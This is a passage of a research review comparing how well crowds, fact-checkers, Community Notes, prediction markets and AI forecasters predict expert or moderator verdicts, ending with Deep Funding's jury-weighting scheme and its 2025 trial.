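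Tech Policy Press's *A Modest Ox* reported that a single fact-checker matched other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time. Crowds of up to 25 people stayed below 63%, or reached 64% if they included only people with high political knowledge. Machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers did better, with the best two reaching 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

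With only 135 articles, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about eight points, so the gap between 68% and 69.4% could easily be chance. Picking the best two of several models also makes those two look better than they are. The evidence that simple majorities did worse than a fact-checker is stronger, but not conclusive.

Resnick and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on 368 articles drawn from both earlier studies. One group only read the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit a link, and a third looked at links the second group had found. In each version, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading each article was. Four journalists, who also searched for evidence, rated the same articles.

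This time the comparison was fair, because the researchers scored every panel against one journalist who wasn't on it. The correlation with that journalist's ratings was 0.65 for one other journalist, 0.70 for the average of two and 0.73 for the average of three.

| | Read only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's correlation with a journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
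| Agreement between raters | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |
| Estimated limit for a very large crowd | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The last row comes from applying the same formula to the crowd. As the crowd grows, its correlation with a journalist approaches $r_{\text{one}}/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $r_{\text{one}}$ is now one rater's correlation with the journalist and $\rho$ is the agreement between raters. Adding people removes individual mistakes but not mistakes the whole crowd shares. People who looked at the same links agreed with each other more and probably shared more mistakes, so a large crowd of them did worse than a large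 crowd of independent searchers.

Some of the benefit of searching may be due to the searchers being more diligent to begin with. Only 28% of the people assigned to search for evidence passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read.

### Why the results differ

The choice of articles doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement, since Resnick and colleagues got similar results on both sets. On the stories from fringe sites, amateurs agreed less with journalists, but journalists also agreed less with each other, and 19 amateurs still did better than three journalists. Political stories may be harder, since even 54 amateurs couldn't match three journalists on the political articles from Allen and colleagues' set.

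Political balance doesn't explain it either, because Godel and colleagues' balanced crowds also stayed below 63%. Timing is a more plausible explanation, though none of the three experiments isolated its effect. The Godel crowds judged stories within three days, often before anyone had published a correction, while the other two studies collected ratings weeks or months later.

How closely amateurs agree with experts also depends on who is in each group. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared journalism students' and freelance workers' ratings of 50 articles about climate science with those of journalists and climate scientists. Agreement varied with the raters' backgrounds and politics, the type of article and the publisher's partisanship.

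Resnick and colleagues typically waited about 18 hours to collect all 54 ratings of an article, a delay that would be a problem for a forum. A crowd that searches for evidence therefore seems better suited to appeals or extra spot checks than to deciding what readers see in the first hour. Resnick and colleagues favoured using such crowds as citizen juries.

### What Reddit votes reveal about moderators' decisions

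On a live forum, people choose what to vote on, and moderators review only some comments. Samory (2021) studied more than two years of moderation logs from 49 subreddits in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*. The logs include comments that moderators explicitly approved, which researchers can rarely identify.

Comments that moderators approved had higher vote scores on average than those they removed or hadn't reviewed. Votes therefore tend to agree with moderators' decisions, but Samory didn't measure how well votes alone predict a decision. Some of the difference may be because removed comments stop attracting votes.

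Approved comments used language more like that of removed comments. They contained more anger, swearing and toxic language than unreviewed comments, and often dealt with controversial subjects or criticised the moderators. It is therefore risky to assume that a moderator would approve every comment still on a site.

Samory trained simple word-count classifiers to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones. They were 74% accurate, but only 58% accurate at separating removed comments from approved ones. They correctly classified just 46% of the approved comments, so they would have removed more than half of what the moderators chose to keep. Classifiers trained on real approvals reached 66% accuracy. Better language models would probably improve all these numbers, but they would still learn the wrong distinction if their training data treated unreviewed comments as approved.

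Votes can help a little when a forum has no record of approvals. When Samory used the unreviewed comments with the lowest scores as stand-ins for approved ones, the classifiers recognised 54% of real approvals. Low-scoring comments may work as stand-ins, even though approved comments have the highest scores, because they are often contentious, like the comments that moderators have to think about. A low score can therefore mean either that a comment breaks the rules or that many readers dislike its opinion.

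### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors, rather than a trusted moderator, rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the core of the method. A rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the program predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

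$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general average and $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is. The program infers a scale of viewpoints from the ratings, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater's and the note's positions on it. The term $i_n$ measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. To appear publicly, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other tests.

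Suppose all raters are at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale and would rate an average note 0.3. If both sides rate a note 1, it gets an $i_n$ of 0.7 and an $f_n$ of 0. If everyone at +1 rates it 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, the best fit is an $i_n$ of 0.2 and an $f_n$ of 0.5, and the note stays hidden. The result is the same even if 80% of the raters are at +1, when a simple vote would approve the note by four to one.

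That example leaves out the penalties that the program puts on large values. For $i_n$, these work roughly like adding nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. A note whose real ratings would eventually give it an $i_n$ of 0.6 needs 18 of them to pass, and one that would eventually reach 0.5 needs 36. This protects against a few unrepresentative ratings, but it delays decisions. X shows about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

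Many of the others may be good. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed all the core tests except the one for $i_n$. A third of them would also pass that test if they received enough further ratings like those they already had.

### Do Community Notes agree with fact-checkers?

The algorithm aims for agreement across viewpoints, not with experts, and it never uses a fact-checker's verdict. Professional fact-checks are therefore an outside test of the notes, and a note could fail that test while still doing what X designed it to do.

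Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, made this comparison when the programme was new and called Birdwatch. They matched tweets that had notes with professional fact-checks of similar claims, then compared the verdicts of the majority of note writers with those of the fact-checkers. For 1,793 tweets, the fact-checkers had given a clear verdict:

| Fact-checkers' verdict | Crowd: misleading | Crowd: not misleading | Crowd tied |
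|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers on 83% of these tweets, but calling every tweet misleading would have produced 89% agreement. The crowd matched 93% of the fact-checkers' negative verdicts and only 8% of their positive ones.

The 8% is probably too low because some tweets contained several claims and some of the matches were wrong. One tweet correctly said that the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, was real, but the matching process paired it with a fact-check of a conspiracy theory about the shooting. The data show that note writers can recognise many false claims. But because people tend to write notes about tweets they consider misleading, the data give little evidence that note writers can tell false claims from true ones.

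The crowd's verdicts aren't fully independent of the professionals' either. Most of the matched tweets repeated claims that professionals had already checked, and PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, was among the sources that note writers cited most. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) also found that notes rely on professional fact-checking. Only 129 of the 2,208 matched tweets had a note that clearly came after the tweet but before the professional check. Those notes arrived about ten times faster than the professional checks, so the crowd can sometimes reach a verdict without relying on professionals.

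Notes that pass the rating system are usually accurate. *CommunityFact* (2026) used helpful notes to label claims as true or false, and its researchers' own factual judgments agreed with 90.3% of the labels. Some of the remaining cases involved contested questions, such as the status of Kashmir. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

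These figures don't count the false posts that never get a note. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% for X's programme, so crowds and professionals evidently choose different things to check.

Wack and Warren (2026) explain in *Fact-check?* that X also never publicly displays notes confirming that a post is accurate. They studied 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. Only 3.3% of the posts had a visible note, although about half of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "false". A post without a note is much like a Reddit comment that no moderator has reviewed, and a model shouldn't treat either as approved.

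### Language models on the same questions

In some tests, language models also agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts from X. According to Wack and Warren's summary, Grok-3, now an old model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

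Experts' disagreements also make a model's mistakes harder to count. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. A fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. A forum that counted every such disagreement as a model error would underestimate the model's accuracy.

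Models also write Community Notes, which human contributors then rate. *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform*, from the think tank R Street, reports that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes but 13.9% of those shown. AI notes were therefore about twice as likely to be shown as human ones. This is evidence of what raters find helpful, but expert judgments of the same notes would better test their accuracy.

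### Making opinions more useful

Political balance probably matters more for trust than for accuracy. Among Allen and colleagues' raters, Democrats agreed with fact-checkers more than Republicans did, and people who knew more about politics also agreed more. But groups of 26 drawn only from the better-performing half did not do significantly better than balanced groups of the same size. Selecting raters mainly saved money, because about half as many were needed to match the level of agreement among fact-checkers.

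Resnick and colleagues found a similar political gap. Among people who searched for evidence, it took three liberals or six conservatives to match one journalist. It's impossible to tell from the ratings whether conservatives made more mistakes or liberals and journalists share a bias. A group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives at least avoids assuming either answer. Equal numbers are less helpful where one group in a society vastly outnumbers another, and Allen and colleagues warned that a simple average could let a majority endorse falsehoods about a minority.

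Better information brings users' judgments closer to experts', but some kinds help much more than others. Showing the publisher's name raised the correlation with fact-checkers by only 0.03 to 0.06. Asking people to find evidence themselves halved the number of people needed to match one journalist, and made it possible to match three journalists. Raters on Community Notes also respond to evidence. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study in which notes that linked to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of a "helpful" rating.

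Weighting raters' judgments can recover information that a simple majority loses, as the improvement from 63% to 68% in Godel and colleagues' study suggests. A forum with too few verdicts to learn these weights could start with a short test of whether raters understand the rules.

The wording of the question probably matters more than the number of possible answers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowds agreed with professional fact-checkers about equally well on almost all the rating scales it tested, although the results for a 100-level scale differed on one of two sets of statements. In the early days of Community Notes, however, raters often marked a note as unhelpful if it confirmed a true post, because the post didn't need a note. Those were reasonable answers to a question about helpfulness, but treating them as judgments of accuracy would have been misleading.

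Resnick and colleagues asked separately how misleading an article was and how much harm it could do. With a single question, some people might have given a false but trivial story a mild rating. A forum could likewise ask "Does this comment insult another user?" separately from "Do you agree with it?"

Allen and colleagues chose not to pay people for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because critics who thought the fact-checkers were biased could then have called the crowd biased too. That makes sense for a company that needs an independent opinion. A forum that has already chosen a trusted moderator has much less reason to avoid such payments.

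## How well have forecasters and markets predicted human evaluators?

People who try to predict an evaluator's verdicts usually do much better than chance, but they are seldom clearly more accurate than predictions based on free information, such as the evaluator's previous verdict or a count of readers' votes. Most of the tests are small, and more of them come from research assessment, grant-making and the courts than from moderation. Unlike the amateurs in the fact-checking experiments, the participants knew they were predicting somebody else's decision, and most could earn money or points for getting it right.

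### One researcher's judgments of a history book

The closest test of the whole scheme took place in 2019 on Foretold, an online forecasting platform. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking a few claims from a book to see how far readers can trust the rest. The organisers chose her for this reputation and because forecasters could study her previously published checks.

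The experiment had four steps:

1. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in Western Europe since 1750. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate.
2. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim, and explained their reasoning in comments. They didn't know which claims she would research.
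3. She drew eight of the ten at random and spent six hours on them.
4. She then saw all the forecasts and could change her answers, but left them as they were.

Van Nostrand's verdict on a claim was a range of probabilities. She might think a claim was about 70% likely to be true, but expect that ten more hours of research could move her estimate to anywhere between 50% and 85%. Forecasters predicted the whole range, and their pay depended on how much they improved on the group's average forecast.

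The participants were 19 people from a mailing list for forecasting experiments, some of them highly skilled, and a group of crowdworkers from Positly, a site for paid online tasks. The crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for the best three.

The first group's average forecast scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. The crowdworkers' average and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates both scored about −4, which is like giving that event a 5% chance.

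A score as bad as −4 usually means overconfidence. The organisers thought the first group's advantage might come largely from averaging several forecasts, which produces a wider, more cautious range. If that is right, Van Nostrand could have achieved part of the improvement without any forecasters by making her first estimates less precise.

The organisers estimated that a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' own time. They also estimated that each dollar spent on forecasters produced about 72% as much improvement as a dollar spent on her. These figures imply that the forecasts delivered about 86% of the improvement that her own research did. The forecasters' main advantage was that they could work in parallel and so cover far more claims than one researcher has time for.

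Most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each claim. If every prediction cost the same and two of them supplied half the total gain, a dollar spent on those two would have bought more than three times as much improvement as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand. But an organiser who hired two people at random might not get the same result, because the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, and later ones could see the running average and may have copied it.

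The experiment has other weaknesses, and its organisers called it an exploration. Before judging, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments with their probabilities and opinions removed, so she relied partly on evidence they had selected. This could have pulled her verdicts towards their predictions. Her verdicts seemed stable, however, changing little after she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later.

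The comparison between the groups is less reliable. The crowdworkers didn't know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, put in less effort and didn't use the more complex kinds of forecast that help to avoid large losses. The organisers added the crowdworkers after the first group had finished. There were only eight verdicts, and the two groups' 95% confidence bands overlapped for most of the experiment. The result is good evidence that a few capable people can predict the verdicts of a researcher they know about, but weak evidence that crowdworkers can't.

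It also did not test rare checks. Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims, so each forecast was far more likely to count than it would be if only 1% of claims were checked.

### Markets on British research assessment

Every few years, expert panels grade the research of British universities, and the grades affect the universities' funding. The 2014 exercise was called the Research Excellence Framework, or REF. The top grade is 4*, for world-leading work. Averaging a department's grades gives it a score between 0 and 4.

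In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran a market on the scores of 33 chemistry departments in the weeks before the results came out. They gave each of 16 researchers and PhD students points worth £30. Participants could bet on eight ranges of scores for each department, and a Hanson-type automated market maker quoted the prices. Before trading began, the same people gave their estimates in a survey.

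| Predictor | Correlation with REF scores | Correlation with REF rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by how well people said they knew each department | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Score in the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

All four predictors did well, and the differences between them are probably noise. With only 31 results to compare (two pairs of departments submitted jointly), the market's correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.85. The traders also didn't clearly improve on the 2008 scores, which were already public.

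The market had smaller errors than the survey, partly because every market opened with equal prices on all eight ranges, which implies a score of 2.75. Half of the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had none, so many predictions stayed near 2.75. This reduced the errors for weaker departments, whose scores were close to that figure, but increased the error for Liverpool, which the market put in the middle of the field at 2.85 and which finished second with 3.50.

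Forecasters also seem to have rated whole departments, while the panel saw only the staff each university chose to enter. The share of staff entered varied widely, and the more selective departments did better than the survey had predicted. The correlation between the share entered and how far a department's result exceeded its prediction was −0.68. A forecaster who predicts a moderator's decision from a comment's full thread would make a similar mistake if the moderator sees only the comment.

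Times Higher Education's *The (predicted) results for the 2014 REF are in* described a rival forecast based on citations rather than trading. Ralph Kenna of Coventry University and his co-authors had found that a department's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers it has, correlated closely with its 2008 result, especially in chemistry and biology. They used it to predict the 2014 results. After those came out, they reported that their predictions had been poor, including their predictions of which departments would rise or fall.

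A department's standing changes slowly, so almost anything that reflects its standing will correlate with its grade. Predicting changes in the grade is harder and more useful, because a university already knows its last grade.

### Predicting grades for individual papers

A second project covered papers instead of departments. Universities choose which papers to submit to the REF, and many first have panels of senior academics give the papers mock grades. *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* (Thomson, 2022) described six markets at three universities that predicted these mock grades for 170 papers. A "yes" bet paid out if the mock panel gave the paper 3* or above (Jisc, *Prediction markets FAQs*, 2020).

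The markets were right more than 70% of the time, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the panels' ratings. The accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 70% of the papers reached 3*, someone who bet "yes" on every paper would also have been right 70% of the time. The correlation is more informative because it shows that the markets could somewhat separate better-rated papers from worse ones.

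Participants probably didn't read most of the papers. The average market had 13 participants and 28 papers, and a typical participant spent an hour and 50 minutes on it, or about four minutes per paper. The full study, *Using prediction markets to estimate ratings of academic research quality* (Thompson, Dreber and colleagues, 2022), compared one market with two kinds of statistical model that used publication data such as citations. The models were about as accurate as the market, and their predictions correlated highly with its final prices. Thompson and colleagues concluded that traders were partly relying on the same data.

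At four minutes each, staff still spend a total of 50 minutes on each paper. Some university representatives thought this was inefficient compared with a small panel, since a department may have hundreds of papers to assess. Thomson suggested a combination that would take less staff time, using a model for papers with very high or very low scores, a market for those in the middle, and a panel only for papers on which the model and the market disagreed. This is close to Dai's proposal for forums, and the case for it is stronger than the case for a market on every paper. The university would still need some random checks to catch mistakes that the model and the market share.

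### Grants and prizes

In 2022 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better decision-making, let outsiders bet on which projects it would fund. It had cut more than 630 applications to 37 finalists, and 28 of them agreed to have their proposals listed on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Clearer Thinking also offered cash prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, as described in *$13,000 of prizes for changing our minds about who to fund*. The 20 most profitable traders shared $10,000, and the rest was for up to 12 people whose information most changed the evaluators' minds.

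The evaluators expected to fund about half of the 28 projects, so a forecaster who knew nothing else could have given each a 50% chance. Some traders clearly knew more. In Clearer Thinking's *Will we fund "Pandemic Prevention Pledge"?*, they argued that a $332,100 project to get British MPs to sign a pledge would achieve little because the pledge consisted of platitudes. The applicant replied that the wording was deliberately weak and would help build a network of sympathetic MPs. Clearer Thinking rejected the project.

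One correct rejection is not enough to measure accuracy. Clearer Thinking did not score the forecasts when it later wrote about what it had learned from the finalists, and it referred readers to Manifold for the funding decisions. Even a full score would be imprecise, since an accuracy of 70% on 28 markets has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The prize for changing the evaluators' minds also complicates the test, because some forecasters were helping to shape the decisions they had bet on.

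Under the rules of Clearer Thinking's tournament, a market paid out if the evaluators selected the project, whether or not the money arrived. A few weeks after the decisions, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation was to provide the money, collapsed. The researchers behind one selected project, on the risk from large volcanic eruptions, said they never received their grant. Because of the rule, bets on the project still depended only on the evaluators' decision and not on the fate of FTX.

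Another set of Manifold markets does have a result. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay competition, the Cause Exploration Prizes, and Manifold's *Prediction tournament* invited people to predict which four of 151 essays would take first or second place. The markets' favourite won first prize, and the essay they ranked fourth was another of the four winners. They missed the other two, and no forecaster had made a net bet in favour of either.

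The markets' top ten included two of the four winners, which is much better than chance, since ten essays drawn at random would include at least one winner only about a quarter of the time. But the ten essays with the most karma on the forum where they appeared also included two winners. Nine of the top ten by karma won a prize or an honourable mention, compared with seven of the markets' top ten. The judges mostly reviewed the essays blind and independently, so they probably weren't just following the votes, but the forecasters may have been.

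Manifold markets also estimate whether a new LessWrong post will finish in the top fifty of the site's annual review, in which users vote on the best posts at least a year after publication. Given the essay prize results, the right baseline for these markets is the post's karma.

Predicting a verdict is even harder when the work doesn't exist yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, investors funded 18 forecasting-related projects, hoping that judges would later pay for the successful ones. Six months later, five judges valued some projects at nothing and others at far more than investors had predicted. Investors could have misjudged the projects' prospects, the judges' tastes or both, so these errors are weak evidence of how predictable the judges were.

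### Rulings of the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is well suited to studying predictions of human decisions because its justices leave long public records and every case it hears ends in a verdict. Before the term that began in October 2002, Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn compared a statistical model with 83 legal experts. The model ignored the legal arguments and used six simple facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from and what kind of party had appealed. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while the experts got 59% right.

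The Court overturns roughly two thirds of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would normally have been more accurate than the experts were. The experts predicted individual justices' votes about as well as the model did, but they had trouble with the moderate justices, whose votes decided close cases. They presumably thought hard about which side had the better argument, when a rough summary of how these justices usually voted would have been more useful.

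Crowds have since done better. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 people in an online Supreme Court tournament, and their best method of combining the predictions was right in 80.8% of cases. They chose it from more than 275,000 methods, so luck probably raised that figure a little. An earlier statistical model by the same researchers was right 70.2% of the time on cases from 1816 to 2015. The time periods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a large group with a few consistently good members seems to be at least as useful as a model on this task.

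### One man's taste in films

Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a direct trial of what Buterin called distilled human judgement. Kleros runs an online court, and its co-founder Clément Lesaege acted as the judge. People suggested films he might like or dislike, and traders predicted how he would rate 16 of them. His ratings of other films were public, so anyone could study his taste.

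Each market predicted the percentile at which Lesaege would rank a film among those he had already rated. If he liked it more than 75% of them, a token for a high score would pay 75 cents and a token for a low score 25 cents. Percentiles avoid the problem that two people who like a film equally may score it 7 and 5 out of 10. Lesaege was to watch only five of the 16 films, and traders on the other 11 would neither gain nor lose.

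Three of the five films were to be those with the highest prices, one was to be picked at random and one by Lesaege. As in a decision market, prices therefore affected which bets would count. A trader who thought the fourth-ranked film was underpriced could buy until it reached the top three, which also guaranteed that the bet would count. Selling an overpriced film could push it out of the top three and probably cancel the bet, so prices near the top were likely to be too high.

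Five verdicts are also too few to measure accuracy. Even if prices and ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99. The three films with the highest prices would probably be rated below their prices anyway, since a film can get a high price either because Lesaege would love it or because traders have overestimated it. A useful trial would need perhaps 50 randomly selected films and a comparison with a simple model of his past ratings. Five verdicts were enough for Kleros, which mainly wanted to test its trading interface before using it for property valuations and grants.

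### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems now forecast world events almost as well as teams of professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a tournament from January to April 2026 with 173 AI bots and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, and did the same for the bots that did best on the other questions.

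The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37, on a scale where zero means the bots and professionals were equally accurate and a negative score means the professionals were better. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so they improved by almost 19 points in under a year. Newer models have come out since the tournament ended.

Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The professional team was more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but there were too few of each kind to be confident about the pattern.

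A bot's performance seems to depend on how it gathers and combines information, as well as on which model it uses. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same simple instructions, and only one finished in the top 20. The overall winner, GreeneiBot2, searched several news and research services in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs.

Predicting a moderator is a different task, and a forecaster who knows a lot about car deliveries may know nothing about what gets a comment removed from a particular subreddit. Older language models did at best moderately better than chance on the Reddit decisions that Alipour and colleagues collected. An evaluator like Van Nostrand, who has published many judgments, should be much easier to predict. An AI forecaster can read all of those judgments before every prediction, which few people would do for a few cents.

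The obvious next test is to repeat the Van Nostrand experiment with AI forecasters, on a few hundred claims instead of ten. In one version, the evaluator should never see the forecasters' evidence.

### What makes the predictions accurate?

A large group doesn't help if nobody in it has relevant information. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, had 39 people trade on whether new experiments would support 22 social-science hypotheses. Neither the markets nor a survey predicted the results well, although there were more than twice as many traders as in the chemistry market. The chemists had probably heard about the departments for years and could look up their 2008 scores, while these traders had no way to look up the results of new experiments.

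Predicting an evaluator is more like the chemistry case if forecasters can study the evaluator's record. This is a good reason for a forum to publish its moderator's past verdicts with short explanations, even though that also helps people who want to get around the rules.

Once a few knowledgeable people have made forecasts, adding more seems to help little. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2024 that small groups of elite forecasters beat much larger groups of ordinary forecasters in a multi-year competition, while markets and polls were statistically tied. Similarly, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did slightly better than the best bot alone, but combining all 173 was clearly worse because the weaker bots reduced accuracy.

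The number of participants matters more when few people take part. The mock REF markets had between 4 and 31 participants, and the busier ones tended to be more accurate. A commenter on *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* suggested that Manifold might have been ahead if it had attracted as many forecasters as Metaculus. The commenter also pointed out that a single trader with enough money can have a large effect on a market price, whereas Metaculus counts everyone's forecast equally. In a market with four traders, that one person may effectively set the prediction.

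A subsidy can partly make up for a shortage of traders. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer, 2009) used a subsidised market maker, which gave people more reason to trade and made trading easier when few others were active. Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with an automated market maker were more accurate than those where traders had to find someone to trade with, especially on questions with little trading.

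A subsidy has to be large enough to pay forecasters to read the entries. Manifold's prizes for predicting the essay competition came to less than $7 per essay. Reading all 151 essays at ten minutes each would have taken about 25 hours, for a share of $1,000 that depended on beating the other traders. Checking the karma and betting on a few favourites made much more sense, but a trader who did that could not have found the two surprise winners. Clearer Thinking offered about $357 per project for forecasts alone, which could justify reading an application properly.

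A forum can't pay anything like $357 per comment. If it wants human forecasts at all, it would probably do better to pay a few people who know the moderator's standards well, and ask them only about comments for which a model's prediction is uncertain. In most of these tests a poll did about as well as a market, so the forum could average their forecasts instead of running a market.

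## What did Deep Funding show when models and markets predicted a jury?

Deep Funding applies Buterin's idea of distilled human judgement by dividing real money among the open-source projects that Ethereum relies on, based on predictions of how expert jurors would value each one. Models have predicted those valuations moderately well. But the organisers have struggled to find willing jurors, and they don't seem to have published any result showing that their market was more accurate than the models.

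The project began in the winter of 2024–25 with a $200,000 prize pool from Buterin, according to kronosapiens, a volunteer who helped design the voting. It aimed to value about 30 core projects, such as Ethereum's main programs and programming languages, and about 5,000 other pieces of software on which those projects depend. A committee could discuss 30 projects, but not 5,000. The process has four steps:

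1. Jurors compare two projects at a time. They choose the one that is more valuable to Ethereum and estimate how many times more valuable it is.
2. A program turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.
3. Modellers or traders predict the weights.
4. The organisers divide the money according to the predictions.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' status report on the second round, gives an example of how the money is divided. If the program go-ethereum has a weight of 0.1 in a $350,000 round, it receives $35,000. If its originality score is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies, which have their own weights.

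### How comparisons become weights

A juror who thinks project $i$ is $r$ times as valuable as project $j$ is estimating the ratio of their weights. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference between two scores, $s_i-s_j\approx\ln r$. Jurors' answers rarely fit together exactly, so the program finds the scores with the smallest total error and converts them into weights:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

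Suppose jurors judge that A is worth 4 times as much as B, B twice as much as C, and A twice as much as C. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that A is worth 8 times as much as C. Minimising the squared errors gives a compromise in which A is worth 2.5 times as much as B and 3.2 times as much as C.

Suppose another juror claims that A is worth 999 times as much as B. Squaring the errors gives this answer a very large influence. Huber loss reduces that influence by squaring only small errors and using a penalty that grows linearly for large ones. In this example, an error counts as large when it exceeds a factor of about 2.7.

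| Comparisons and method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three, either method | 58.4% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| With the 999-fold answer, squared errors | 88.4% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| With the 999-fold answer, Huber loss | 69.9% | 14.3% | 15.8% |

Huber loss makes the extreme answer less damaging, but A still gains more than 11 percentage points from it.

### Tokens that pay only after an evaluation

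*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes how traders can bet on the jury's weights. (Lesaege also judged the films in Kleros' market.) For the core projects, one dollar buys a set of tokens, one for each project, and each token pays out according to its project's weight. If the jury gives a project 3%, its token pays 3 cents. The jury's comparisons produce a weight for every core project in the market, so the payouts don't depend on a spot check.

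The jury can't assess every project's originality or dependencies, so the tokens for those questions pay only if the jury does the evaluation. Suppose the jury will evaluate the originality of two projects out of four. One dollar buys four claims, one on each project. A claim pays 50 cents if the jury evaluates its project and nothing otherwise, so the full set always pays one dollar. A trader can split a claim into an UP token, which receives a share of the payment equal to the originality score, and a DOWN token, which receives the rest.

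If an UP token costs 60% of a claim, a trader who expects a score of 80% can swap her claim for 1.67 UP tokens.

| | She keeps the claim | She swaps it for UP tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Jury gives 80% | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| Jury gives 40% | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| No evaluation | Nothing | Nothing |

The swap makes no difference if there is no evaluation, so she only has to consider what score the jury would give. She can also bet on all four projects with the same dollar, which solves the problem of tying up money in markets that may never settle.

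It works properly only if the choice of projects is unrelated to their scores. Yeung and colleagues assume random selection when they explain the originality tokens, but they also propose evaluating projects whose prices are volatile or whose evaluation someone pays for. Either rule could bring back the distortion that selective checks cause in other markets.

Lesaege's film market had a related problem. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* attributes part of the gap between prices and ratings to the comparison group, which was the films he had already rated. He was more likely to remember and rate films he liked, so new films were compared with an unusually good selection. The organisers thought the prices would have been closer to his ratings if the comparison had covered every film he had watched.

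### The 2025 trial

In late 2025 the organisers used about 700 comparisons of 45 projects to settle both a modelling contest and a market. The contest received 30 entries, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model's weights. Traders staked over $10,000 in the market, which ran on a platform called Seer. Ten model builders received a subsidy to trade. Five of them made a profit and three made a minor loss, but the status report doesn't include results for the other two.

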